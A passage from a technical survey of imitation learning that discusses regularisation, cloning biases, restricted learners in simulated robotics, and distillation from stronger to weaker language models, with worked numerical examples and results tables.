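After Orsini and colleagues added absorbing states, the form of the reward still mattered. AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations generated by a program, and GAIL's did best with human demonstrations. The human episodes varied in length and some lasted more than 200 steps, whereas the learner's always lasted 200, so the learner may have been unable to match the human demonstrations exactly. In that case, the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward stays finite, while the reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's can become infinite. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this explains why the best reward depended on the demonstrator, but they had only two tasks with human demonstrations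 to test this on.

### Quadratic penalties and kinds of entropy

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared their algorithm LS-IQ with IQ-Learn on simulated robots, using between 1 and 25 demonstrations. LS-IQ matched or beat IQ-Learn and the other methods they tested. The researchers tuned the weights of the reward penalty and the entropy term separately for each task, so the comparison does not show how return changes with either weight.

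Tests of LS-IQ's individual parts suggest that the penalty was not the main reason for the improvement. Both algorithms average the same quadratic penalty over expert and learner, and LS-IQ's correction to the policy update made little difference. Fixing the target value of expert actions helped much more, although it introduces bias.

The treatment of absorbing states also mattered. In a small navigation task, an agent had to reach a central goal without entering an area that ended the episode. IQ-Learn gives absorbing states a value of zero, which did not penalise the agent enough for entering that area, so the agent often failed to reach the goal. It succeeded with LS-IQ's rule. IQ-Learn also did poorly on the walking tasks where falling ends the episode, and Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect the same cause.

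Jeon and colleagues varied the kind of entropy and measured distance from the expert as well as return. They used *Tsallis entropy*, which for a choice among separate actions is

$$\mathcal{T}_q(\pi)=\frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1-\sum_a\pi(a)^q\Big).$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. The researchers trained learners with $q=1$, $1.5$ and $2$ on four simulated robots, each with 100 demonstrations and five runs per setting. The expert was a program with known action probabilities, so they could calculate its divergence from the learner in the states the learner visited.

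On three of the four robots, every setting reached the expert's return, but their divergences from the expert differed greatly. In most cases $q=2$ gave the smallest divergence and $q=1$ the largest, even when the researchers measured all three learners with the same divergence. On the fourth robot, the four-legged Ant, no setting reached the expert's return within two million steps.

Regularisation bias probably does not explain this result, because the method's exact solution is the expert's policy for every $q$. The remaining differences must come from finite data, the networks or incomplete training. Jeon and colleagues say they arise because a higher $q$ makes the objective more sensitive to small errors.

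Changing $q$ also changes the strength of the penalty. Suppose the expert and the learner each draw a steering value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their means differ by 0.05. The divergence is then 0.5 for $q=1$ and about 2.5 for $q=2$. Some of the benefit of $q=2$ could therefore come from a larger penalty on the same mistake. Testing several penalty strengths for each $q$ would show how much.

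Jeon and colleagues varied the regulariser's weight between 1, 5 and 10 in a simpler navigation task with eight directions of movement. Weights above 1 led to better learned rewards, which they judged by training a new learner on each reward. But the smallest divergence from the expert was about the same as behaviour cloning achieved with the same 1,000 demonstrations. When demonstrations are plentiful, a more elaborate regularised method may improve little on behaviour cloning.

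### Cloning and fine-tuning

In behaviour cloning, a regulariser can make the learner's probabilities less accurate without changing its most likely action. Label smoothing, for example, mixes each recorded action with a uniform distribution over all actions. With two actions, a deterministic expert and 10% smoothing, the best learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.95. If it samples its actions, it matches the expert on ten choices in a row about 60% of the time, whereas it always matches the expert if it takes the most likely action.

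Weight decay has a similar effect in a small model. Suppose a learner has one adjustable score per action, and we add 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the cloning loss. The learner's probability of taking the common action falls from 0.9 to 0.82 for the expert that takes it 90% of the time, and from 1 to 0.89 for a deterministic expert. The effect is harder to predict in a large network, because the same weights affect the policy in many states.

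Whether such a bias matters therefore depends on how the learner chooses actions after training. Orsini and colleagues found that removing the randomness from a trained policy improved its performance, though this was in adversarial imitation, not behavioural cloning.

Validation loss, the average log-loss on demonstrations held back from training, can therefore also be a poor guide to when to stop training. Suppose a learner early in training gives the expert's action a probability of 0.8 in 90% of states and 0.4 in the rest, where it gives a wrong action a higher probability. Its validation loss is 0.29. Later it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 in 95% of states and 0.0001 in the rest, and its loss rises to 0.47. Early stopping would keep the earlier policy, which is worse because it ranks a wrong action above the expert's in twice as many states.

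Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that the policy checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was often much less successful at the task than the best checkpoint from the same training run.

Dropout can help by removing a misleading shortcut, such as predicting braking from earlier braking. For *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network had to use other information to predict the driver's actions. This kind of dropout can make predictions on recorded drives less accurate, because past motion is a useful predictor there, and still make the network drive more safely.

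Fine-tuning a language model on example answers, another form of cloning, tends to make the model's answers less varied. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the usual log-loss with an objective related to reverse KL plus an entropy term. Models trained this way performed about as well on later tasks as those fine-tuned with log-loss, and they gave more varied answers, which helped when they could make several attempts.

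A made-up example shows why the number of attempts matters. One model always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 60% of problems. A more varied model is right 85% of the time on those same problems and 10% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 60% of problems and the second 55%. With ten attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, the first still solves 60% and the second about 86%.

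A KL penalty towards the starting model pulls the learner away from the expert on prompts like those in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations always use a certain format that the starting model uses 20% of the time. With forward KL for both the imitation loss and the penalty, the best learner uses the format 93% of the time when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and only 60% when $\lambda=1$. On prompts unlike any demonstration, only the penalty applies, so it helps the model keep skills it already had. If results are averaged over both kinds of prompt, a gain on one could offset a loss on the other and hide it.

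### Learners that beat their experts

Moving away from the expert can also raise the return. In the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, some learners trained on human demonstrations earned much higher returns than the demonstrators. In the hammering task, the top 1% of configurations finished with a return of at least about 9,900, while the human demonstrations averaged about 3,100. In the door task, the figures were about 1,900 and 800.

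These learners had unusual advantages. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations were failures, and note that a person might stop before fully opening the door, although the reward is highest when it is fully open. They also ranked the configurations by the true reward, which an imitation learner has no access to. Performance at the 95th percentile was much lower, slightly above the human's in hammering and below it in the door task.

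*Transcendence* (2024), a chess study, produced a similar effect by changing only how a trained model chose its moves. The researchers trained transformers to predict moves in human games, with a different cap on the players' ratings for each model. At a very low sampling temperature, where a model nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 played better than any player in their training data. The model with a cap of 1,500 did not, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

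Suppose a group of players finds the best move 60% of the time and makes each of ten different mistakes 4% of the time. A perfect imitator matches these frequencies when it samples normally. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so the imitator finds the best move 96% of the time at $T=0.5$, and this rate approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. In that limit, the total variation distance between the imitator and the players is 0.4 at each move, entirely because the imitator no longer makes the players' mistakes.

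This is the same distribution that reverse KL selects for a single choice when the total entropy weight is $T$ instead of one. The bias helps because the players' mistakes differ. If 60% of them made the same mistake, a low temperature would make the imitator repeat it every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls the removal of scattered mistakes "skill denoising". It distinguishes this from two other ways of outperforming the experts, which are choosing the right expert for each problem and combining skills that no single expert has.

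More entropy may help when several learners interact. An opponent can exploit a copied policy by steering the game into states the demonstrations never covered. *Matching Multiple Experts* measures this exploitability with the *Nash gap*, the most that any one player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The gap can be large even if the learners copy the experts perfectly in every state the experts visit.

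In the paper's small experiment, two players take turns chasing each other on a grid of six squares. The researchers calculated an equilibrium for the game with an entropy term, added random errors to it to simulate imperfect imitation, and found each player's best response to the other. At higher temperatures, the same amount of error tended to change the best responses less.

A smaller change in the best response lowers the paper's upper bound on the Nash gap. With two players and a discount of 0.8, the bound is

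$$25\,(4\epsilon+\delta),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the imitation error and $\delta$ the largest change in a best response. For $\epsilon=0.01$, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the bound from 8.5 to 3.5, while no gap in this game can exceed 10. But the bound is loose, and the paper warns that a higher temperature does not necessarily reduce the Nash gap itself. The temperature also changed the equilibrium that served as the expert, so the experiment does not show what happens when a learner adds entropy while copying a fixed expert.

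### Bias, overfitting or better optimisation

When a penalty raises the return, the cause could be a helpful bias, less overfitting to a few demonstrations, or easier training. Most of these experiments cannot distinguish the three. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations throughout, and Chirra and colleagues used 10. Al-Hafez and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but tuned the penalty separately for each task.

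Crossing several penalty strengths with several amounts of data would separate bias from overfitting. Take the expert with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a learner with a forward-KL penalty towards the uniform policy at $\lambda=0.1$. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the learner's probability for the common action:

| Demonstrations | No penalty | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
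| 10 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.037 |

The penalty helps slightly with 10 demonstrations, because it reduces the error due to chance. Above about 12 demonstrations it increases the error overall, and with 1,000 the error is nearly all bias. Someone who ran the experiment with only 10 demonstrations would conclude that the penalty helps and see no sign that it hurts with more data.

Testing whether the penalty improves optimisation requires a different control. If the expert is a program, it can supply new demonstrations throughout training, which removes overfitting to a fixed set. The experimenter can train one group of learners with the penalty and another without it, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Halfway through, the experimenter removes the penalty from some of the penalised learners and continues training them with the same data and learning rate. If they then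 move towards the expert, the penalty was keeping them away from it. If they stay close to the expert while the learners that never had a penalty remain farther away, the penalty helped training find a better policy.

Experimenters should measure both the policy's distance from the expert and its return, because a bias can move the policy further from the expert while improving its return. Fixed-length episodes, or learned rewards for absorbing states, would keep the sign of the reward from affecting the result. These experiments are most practical when the expert is a program, because human experts take time to give new demonstrations and their action probabilities are unknown.

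## Experiments that restrict the learner in simulated control

In a simulator, an experimenter can make a working expert impossible to copy by blocking the expert's route, changing the learner's body, hiding part of what the learner sees or limiting the form of the learner's policy. Because everything else can stay the same, these experiments come closer than most to measuring misspecification error by itself.

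### Blocked routes and altered bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested GUITAR, their method of practising from chosen starting states, on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert reached the goal through the upper corridor, but a block forced the learner to use the lower one. The upper route earned a reward of 1.0 and the lower route 0.9, so even the best possible learner scored 0.1 below the expert.

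Two of the learners used behaviour cloning, one on the expert's recordings alone and one on those plus recordings of a policy that took the lower corridor. Three others used adversarial imitation with identical expert data and settings, and differed only in where their practice episodes began: at the normal start, in states from the expert's recordings, or in states along the lower route. Over ten random seeds, the adversarial learner that started along the lower route solved the maze, the other two did not, and behaviour cloning also did poorly.

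The test was easier than the problem a designer would face in two ways. The lower-route states came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning to solve the blocked maze. The classifier that supplied the learned reward also received only the robot's position along one axis, because the two routes differed along the other. A classifier given both coordinates could have penalised the learner for being in the only corridor open to it. A designer without a reward would have to know in advance which parts of the expert's behaviour the learner should match.

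In a milder version of the blocked-maze experiment, the learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, before it could reach the second half of the maze. Across five seeds, the learner learned faster when it started from states it could reach than when it started from the expert's states, but the advantage was smaller than in the blocked maze.

The researchers also changed the learner's body. They enlarged every leg part of the Ant robot by 38% and shifted its joint ranges by 10 degrees. They enlarged the Humanoid's right thigh by 50% and changed the range of its left knee. The altered robots could not take up the expert's exact postures, so they could not practise from the expert's states. They learned faster when they practised from the states of a policy trained on the new body than when they practised from the normal start (five seeds). Cloning again did poorly.

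Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also tested their proposal to have the learner practise from states visited by a mediocre policy. They created that policy by making the expert act at random in 25% of steps for the Ant and 5% for two other robots. Recordings of the mediocre policy helped where a policy cloned from them performed reasonably well, but not on the Humanoid, where the cloned policy performed badly. The robots' bodies were unaltered, so the test does not show whether mediocre recordings help a learner that cannot copy its expert.

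### Experts that see more than the learner

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied when a learner should copy an expert that sees the simulator's full state, and when it should learn from reward instead. Their learners controlled a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a dog from the last three camera images. The images left out much of the state. A network trained to reconstruct the humanoid's state from images had an error of 0.006 for the left elbow's angle but 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1.

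Without added noise, DAgger had the highest return on all three tasks and converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behavioural cloning did about as well as DAgger on the walker but worse on the humanoid and the dog. Each result comes from five runs.

The researchers then added motor noise to every action, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning caught up with DAgger and then outperformed it. Providing more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

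A simple example shows why random dynamics make the expert harder to copy. Suppose the state has two equally likely values, each requiring a different action, and the learner's sensor reports the wrong value 1% of the time. If the state never changes, the learner can combine its readings, and it takes about 0.02 wrong actions on average over 100 steps. If the state is drawn afresh at every step, old readings are useless, and the average rises to one wrong action.

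Song and colleagues prove a general version, in which an observation identifies the state with probability $1-\delta$ and can be anything otherwise. With deterministic dynamics, a learner that remembers its whole history can stay within a total variation distance of order $\delta$ of the expert, whatever the horizon $H$. On some tasks with random dynamics, every learner's distance from the expert is at least of order $\min(1,\delta H)$.

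For a learner that sees only the last $L$ observations, the deterministic bound has an extra term, $2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ is the number of states. With $\delta=0.01$, 100 states and 100 steps, this term falls below 0.1 only when $L$ is at least 8. The successful learners used three images, so the theory explains the trend better than it predicts how many observations a learner needs.

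The lower bound also concerns distance from the expert, and reinforcement learning cannot bring the learner any closer. It gets a higher return only where an uncertain learner should do something other than average the expert's actions, such as taking the safe option when it cannot tell which door is good. Song and colleagues checked their explanation of when reinforcement learning does well by measuring how much a short history of images loses compared with ten images. The loss was largest on the dog task, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best return, so the measure does not explain the differences between tasks.

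In another experiment, they varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps and scaled rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more. For a given error in predicting the expert's actions, cloning lost much more return in longer episodes than in shorter ones, while DAgger lost only slightly more. Foster and colleagues had found that cloning's losses grew little with episode length on similar tasks when the policy class contained the expert. The two studies suggest that misspecification, more than a shortage of data, makes cloning errors grow with episode length.

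### Why a noisier expert can be easier to copy

A learner can do better by copying an expert other than the best one for the task. Song and colleagues trained experts under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, then had learners copy each of them in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise were easier to predict from images, and their learners got more reward than the one that copied the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog.

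Suppose a robot must pass a post with a narrow gap on its left and a wide one on its right. A precise expert takes whichever gap is nearer. If the learner's camera cannot show which is nearer, the learner averages the two directions and may hit the post. An expert trained with motor noise avoids the narrow gap, because a random push there would cause a collision. This expert always goes right, so the learner can copy it without knowing which gap is nearer.

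Training the expert with noise helps the learner only if the noise makes the expert act more alike in states that the learner can't tell apart. Too much noise could leave no reliable action in some states and make the expert's choices less predictable again. When Song and colleagues removed the motor noise from the learner's environment, the benefit disappeared, and the best expert to copy was one trained without noise.

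### Fitting the expert to the learner

Training with noise may happen to make an expert easier to copy, but a designer can also do this deliberately. In 2012, He, Daumé and Eisner proposed an early method called coaching. The coach recommends good actions that the learner's current policy already comes close to choosing, even if the expert's action is slightly better. As the learner improves, the coach's recommendations move towards the expert's actions.

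Li and colleagues take this further with guided policy optimisation, in which the expert learns from reward and then moves back towards the learner in each round. In their example, the good door gives a reward of 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and this method can lead the learner to the better choice, the left door. Suppose expert and learner both start by opening the left door half the time. Because the left door's reward is larger, one round of training might raise the expert's probability of opening it by 0.10 when it is good, but lower that probability by only 0.05 when it is bad. The learner copies the average and opens the left door with probability 0.525. The expert returns to 0.525 in both cases, and the next round raises the probability further. If the expert had been trained to completion before the learner copied it, the learner would have stayed at 0.5.

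The researchers tested guided policy optimisation on simulated robots, using ten seeds. The learner received no joint velocities and only noisy readings of everything else. Methods that relied on an already trained expert did well on just two of the robots, and their performance fell quickly as the noise increased. The two main versions of guided policy optimisation, which also trained the learner directly on reward, did best overall. A version that relied on imitation alone usually did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with a value function that saw the full state. Imitating a suitable expert therefore helped, but it did not replace training on reward.

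The method again did best (three seeds) on most of the 15 memory tasks, such as card games in which the learner has to recall earlier cards. In one task, a version trained purely by imitation beat one trained without it. A learner with a good enough memory can reconstruct what the expert sees in these tasks, whereas sensor noise can permanently remove information.

But on the hardest card-counting task, both versions of the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. A looser limit on the distance between expert and learner had helped on an easier task, where the learner could still imitate the expert. On the hardest task, the learner's memory failed and the expert moved too far from what the learner could imitate. The right limit therefore depends on the learner's abilities, which the designer may not know before training.

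### RAIL and what its expert loses

RAIL, a method from Mammadov and colleagues, keeps the expert from using information that the learner lacks. One network encodes the expert's observation as a vector, and another encodes the learner's observation of the same moment. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes vectors from different moments apart. Information that only the expert has does not help match the pairs, so the networks tend to drop it.

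A single policy then chooses actions from these vectors. It learns from reward using the expert's vectors, but uses the learner's vectors when deployed. Another term in the objective keeps changes to the networks from disturbing the policy's current behaviour.

The reward must not be used to train the networks that produce the vectors, because they would learn to include hidden information, which raises the reward. When Mammadov and colleagues used the reward to train these networks in Corners, one of their test tasks, the expert still succeeded every time, but the learner succeeded only 28% of the time.

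They used four environments:

- Corners: an agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the expert knows which.
- TunnelVision: an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The expert sees all the neighbouring cells, and the learner sees only the three in front of it.
- CollectHealth: an agent collects objects of the right kind.
- QuarterCheetah: a simulated robot runs, and the learner sees partly masked images.

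The table shows the expert's result followed by the learner's, averaged over five seeds. The results are success rates for the first three environments and return for the last. SITT, an earlier method, lowers the expert's reward for actions that the learner has trouble matching.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 → 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.12 | 1.00 → 0.28 | 2,187 → −268 |
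| DAgger | 1.00 → 0.38 | 1.00 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 2,187 → −484 |
| SITT | 0.93 → 0.37 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.49 | 963 → 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 2,628 → 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without an expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

Learners with no expert solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, so copying an unsuitable expert was much worse than having none. DAgger, which asks that expert for more advice, helped little in either task.

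RAIL's expert loses more than the success rates suggest, because they don't count the steps it takes. An expert that knows the right corner can reach it in 4 steps. One that doesn't can do no better than visit the corners in turn, reaching them after 4, 12, 20 and 28 steps, or 16 on average. Both succeed within the limit of 60 steps, so their success rates are the same. But each step has a penalty of 0.01, so the average total reward falls from 0.96 to 0.84, before any discounting.

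To test whether RAIL had removed the hidden information, the researchers trained another network to predict it from the expert's vectors at the start of an episode in Corners. This network identified the target corner 25.4% of the time, which is about chance, but it predicted the agent's position perfectly.

In QuarterCheetah, the restricted expert earned a higher return than the unrestricted one. A policy can ignore extra information, so having it cannot lower the best achievable return. RAIL must therefore have made training easier, which means the restriction alone does not explain the improvement in the learner's return.

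When a method changes the expert, a smaller gap between expert and learner does not always mean a better learner. SITT reduced the gap in QuarterCheetah from 2,455 to 242, partly by making the expert much worse. RAIL without its term for stable behaviour had a gap of 9, compared with 117 for the full method, but its learner's return was 2,343, compared with 2,510 for the full method. The learner's own return, or its gap from the original expert, is a fairer measure.

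### Committing to several actions at once

A limit on the form of the policy can also help the learner. With action chunking, the learner carries out $\ell$ actions before it observes the state again, whereas the expert may react at every step. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent the exponential growth of error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for smooth policies.

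Their first result is for systems that are stable without feedback, where the effect of a small push shrinks by a factor $\rho<1$ per step, apart from a constant $C$. Let $E_{rec}$ be the learner's total squared error in predicting actions on the expert's recordings. Let $E_{use}$ be the total squared difference between the states and actions of learner and expert when each runs by itself, capped at 1 per step. Then

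$$E_{use}\le K\,E_{rec}\qquad\text{if}\qquad \ell>\frac{\log q(L,C)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where $L$ limits how sharply a policy reacts to a change in state, and $q$ is a polynomial. The factor $K$ depends on $L$, $C$ and $\rho$ but not on the horizon. The learner's chunks must also be ones that a stable policy would produce in some stable system, though that system need not be the real one.

The chunks must be long enough for the system's own stability to damp the learner's errors. If $q=100$ and $\rho=0.7$, chunks of 13 actions are enough. If $\rho=0.99$, the bound requires 459 actions, which is too long for a robot that may need to react to unexpected events. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds them at the position the policy outputs.

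The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that learned to hang a tool on a frame from 100 expert trajectories. The learner saw the full state, so missing information could not explain any benefit from chunking. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead had a smaller effect. This agrees with the theory, in which predicting many actions gives no protection if the learner carries out only the first.

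For systems that are unstable without feedback, chunking is not enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended. They leave the other demonstrations free of noise, because noise can shift the expert's average path. In some tasks, a learner trained only on noisy demonstrations would still have an error of order $\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, even with far more data.

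On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, cloning with enough noise performed about as well as methods that collect new expert data in several rounds. On the Humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes performed too poorly to reach useful states. The noise in these experiments exposes recoveries that the expert can already perform, whereas in the experiments of Song and colleagues it led the expert to learn a different policy.

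### One way of acting or several

In the derivations, a learner limited to a single bell curve averaged two routes and steered into the obstacle. Robot researchers often give this as a reason to use *generative policies*, such as diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small refinements. Such a policy can go left or right, depending on the noise.

*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) finds that this ability does not explain the success of generative policies on common cloning benchmarks. Their advantage comes from computing an action in several steps, provided that training supervises the intermediate steps and includes a suitable amount of randomness. A simple policy that computes its action in two steps, trained by regression, performs about as well as flow policies, a widely used generative type.

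Averaging can still be unsafe when the expert has a real choice between routes. If the expert steers to −1 or +1 at one fork in a 200-step episode and has one sensible action everywhere else, averaging adds only 0.005 to the mean squared error but can cause a collision. *MARS Policy* (2026) observes that robots need several options only at some points in a task, so it uses a generative policy for ambiguous decisions and more efficient regression elsewhere.

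A learner may not use every approach that its policy class can represent. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), an ordinary diffusion policy learned to push a T-shaped block into place from demonstrations of two approaches, but it used the less common one in only 2.4% of its runs. It concentrated on fewer approaches as training went on. The policy class can represent both approaches, so misspecification is probably not the cause. Changing how training pairs random noise with recorded actions raised the less common approach's share to 35% without much effect on success.

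Preserving the expert's variety may have reduced success on two tasks with four demonstrated approaches. The new method used all four, while the ordinary policy had lost some. Success fell from 100% with the ordinary policy to 93.3% with the new method when placing a shoe, and from 86.7% to 73.3% when rotating an object with a QR code. These rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so the drops could be as small as one extra failed run on the first task and two on the second. A designer who needs only one reliable approach may still prefer the ordinary policy, though it is less faithful to the expert.

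### How the experimenter's choices affect the result

In a simulator, the experimenter can remove a restriction and rerun the test. Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the information they had been missing, and every comparison method then matched or came close to the expert. The missing information had therefore caused most of the earlier shortfall. This check is much harder on a physical robot, because its camera can't capture everything that matters.

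But the experimenter also decides how much a restriction matters. With 60 steps, a learner in Corners has time to visit all four corners. With 20 steps it could visit only three, so its success rate could not exceed 75%, and with 10 steps the maximum would be 25%. An expert that knew the right corner would succeed every time under any of these limits. The researchers likewise chose the unavoidable gap of 0.1 in the blocked maze, and Song and colleagues chose the amount of motor noise. These experiments can show which restrictions cause a loss and which methods reduce it, but estimating the loss for a particular robot requires measuring that robot on its task.

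## Experiments with language models that imitate stronger ones

The closest equivalent in language models to removing a restriction in a simulator is to train a copy of the learner to be the expert. Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then trained the original model to imitate the copy. Both models have the same architecture and training can change every weight, so the learner can represent this expert exactly.

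### An expert from the learner's own family

The researchers used three tasks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Learner | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine three or four numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K: school maths word problems | Llama-3.2-3B, after some training on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, over 95% correct |
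| DeepScaleR: competition maths | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning (behaviour cloning on written answers) raised the learner to the accuracy of the expert from its own family. On-policy distillation from the same expert scored no higher and learned no faster. Learners fine-tuned on the outside solutions fell well short of those who wrote them. They also did much worse on Countdown problems with larger numbers than they had trained on. After GSM8K training, their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 for learners with an expert from their own family.

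This agrees with the result of Foster and colleagues that cloning is enough when the policy class contains the expert. But the experts also differed in how close they were to the learner's starting point. The own-family expert started from the same weights as the learner and was trained with a small penalty for moving far from them, so its answers were already fairly likely under the learner. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp writes in its own style and has no such connection to the learner. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of realisability from the effect of this closeness. An expert with the learner's architecture but a very different training history would separate them. If fine-tuning fell short with that expert as well, the obstacle would be reaching the right weights, since weights that reproduce the expert would certainly exist.

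This comparison also had no learner that imitated an outside expert on-policy, so it shows where fine-tuning falls short but not whether on-policy distillation would have done better there. "Matching the expert" here means equal accuracy, not equal behaviour. On Countdown, the researchers sampled each token from only the most likely ones, which together had 70% of the probability, and this hides many differences among less likely tokens.

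### Two outside experts of equal size

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with outside experts. A 1.5B learner imitated one of two 7B experts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B or Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Its average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 25.0% to 27.1% with the first expert and to 32.8% with the second (three runs each). On the 60 problems, that is about one more correct answer with the first expert and five more with the second.

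Both experts have the same number of parameters, and both are too large for the learner to represent, so neither their size nor whether they are realisable explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues explain it with their alignment condition, which is that the expert's preferences match the reward among the policies the learner can reach. They estimated the resulting bound from 600 answers by each of 162 versions of the learner saved during training, and it was smaller for Skywork throughout.

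The estimate requires learners that are already trained, so it cannot help a designer choose an expert in advance. Skywork's developers made their model by giving DeepSeek's 7B model further reinforcement learning, and it solves more AIME problems than the original. Its greater ability would therefore explain the result equally well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a stronger expert whose preferences match the reward less well.

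### Can an expert be too strong?

Several studies from 2025 found that a stronger expert can produce a worse learner. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues found that models of up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short solutions, or from a smaller expert, than from the strongest expert's long reasoning. Mixing the two kinds of solution helped. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* reports that the best expert size grows in proportion to the learner's size. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that as the expert improved, the learner's loss could first fall and then rise. They attribute this to a difference in what the two models can learn, which depends on training as well as size.

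In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models, each to imitate the next size up, by minimising reverse KL on correct written solutions. The table shows the gain in percentage points on OlympiadBench (competition maths) and HumanEval (programming), and how far ahead the expert was before training, calculated from the paper's scores for each model size.

| Learner | Expert | Maths gain | Expert's maths lead | Code gain | Expert's code lead |
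|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 4.30 | 15.7 | 3.66 | 24.4 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 2.58 | 11.2 | 2.44 | 15.9 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.00 | 1.9 | 1.83 | 9.2 |
| 8B | 14B | −1.03 | not given | 0.61 | not given |

Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of imitation helps most below 2B parameters, because larger learners can already follow most of the solutions. A simpler explanation may be that the larger learners were already closer to their experts. In code, the first three learners closed 15%, 15% and 20% of the distance to their experts, so the gains shrank roughly in proportion to that distance. In maths, the first two closed 27% and 23%, and the third started almost level with its expert.

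The code results are also uncertain. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the four gains amount to six, four, three and one problems, and each comes from a single training run. The code training set had 120 examples, so 800 steps of 16 examples each would go through it more than 100 times.

They also measured more directly what a learner can use. They took 1,000 correct solutions, revealed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had the learner try to finish it four times. The average success rate, which they call *prefix recovery*, rose from 71% for the 0.6B model to 85% for the 1.7B and 92% for the 4B. Most of the rise came from a "fragile" group of solutions that the smallest model often failed to finish. Success rose from 48% to 85% on this group and from 94% to 99% on the rest. If they selected the fragile group from the same measurements, regression to the mean accounts for part of its rise.

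Prefix recovery predicted where the choice of training objective mattered more. In a separate experiment, reverse KL beat training on the recorded tokens by 15.8 points when the learner trained on fragile solutions and by 8.8 points when it trained on stable ones. At a fragile step, the recorded token shows only one way to continue, and the learner may not manage what follows, whereas the expert's full probabilities also show the alternatives. This suggests testing, before training, whether the learner can finish a solution after seeing most of it. If it cannot, a simpler solution may teach it more.

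Other results give less support to the idea that an expert can be too strong. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, trained a 0.6B learner on experts of 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and the expert's size barely affected the learner's entropy. But the experts' developers had trained all three to imitate the same larger models, so their predictions were probably similar. In the AIME test, the stronger of two experts of equal size produced the better learner. A stronger expert may therefore do no harm as long as it doesn't also write in a way the learner cannot follow. The 2025 studies changed the expert's strength and its way of writing at the same time.

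A learner can also perform poorly because the expert is too weak. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed small networks in which the expert misses one factor that affects the true answer. Making this factor more important steadily increases the learner's error on the task, but doesn't change how well it imitates the expert, because the factor never enters the training signal. Hara and Hino suggest tracking both imitation error and task error. If the learner imitates badly, its own capacity is a likely cause, but if it imitates well and still fails the task, a larger learner won't help.

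### Low-rank adapters as a policy class

A designer can restrict a learner without making it smaller. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W+BA,$$

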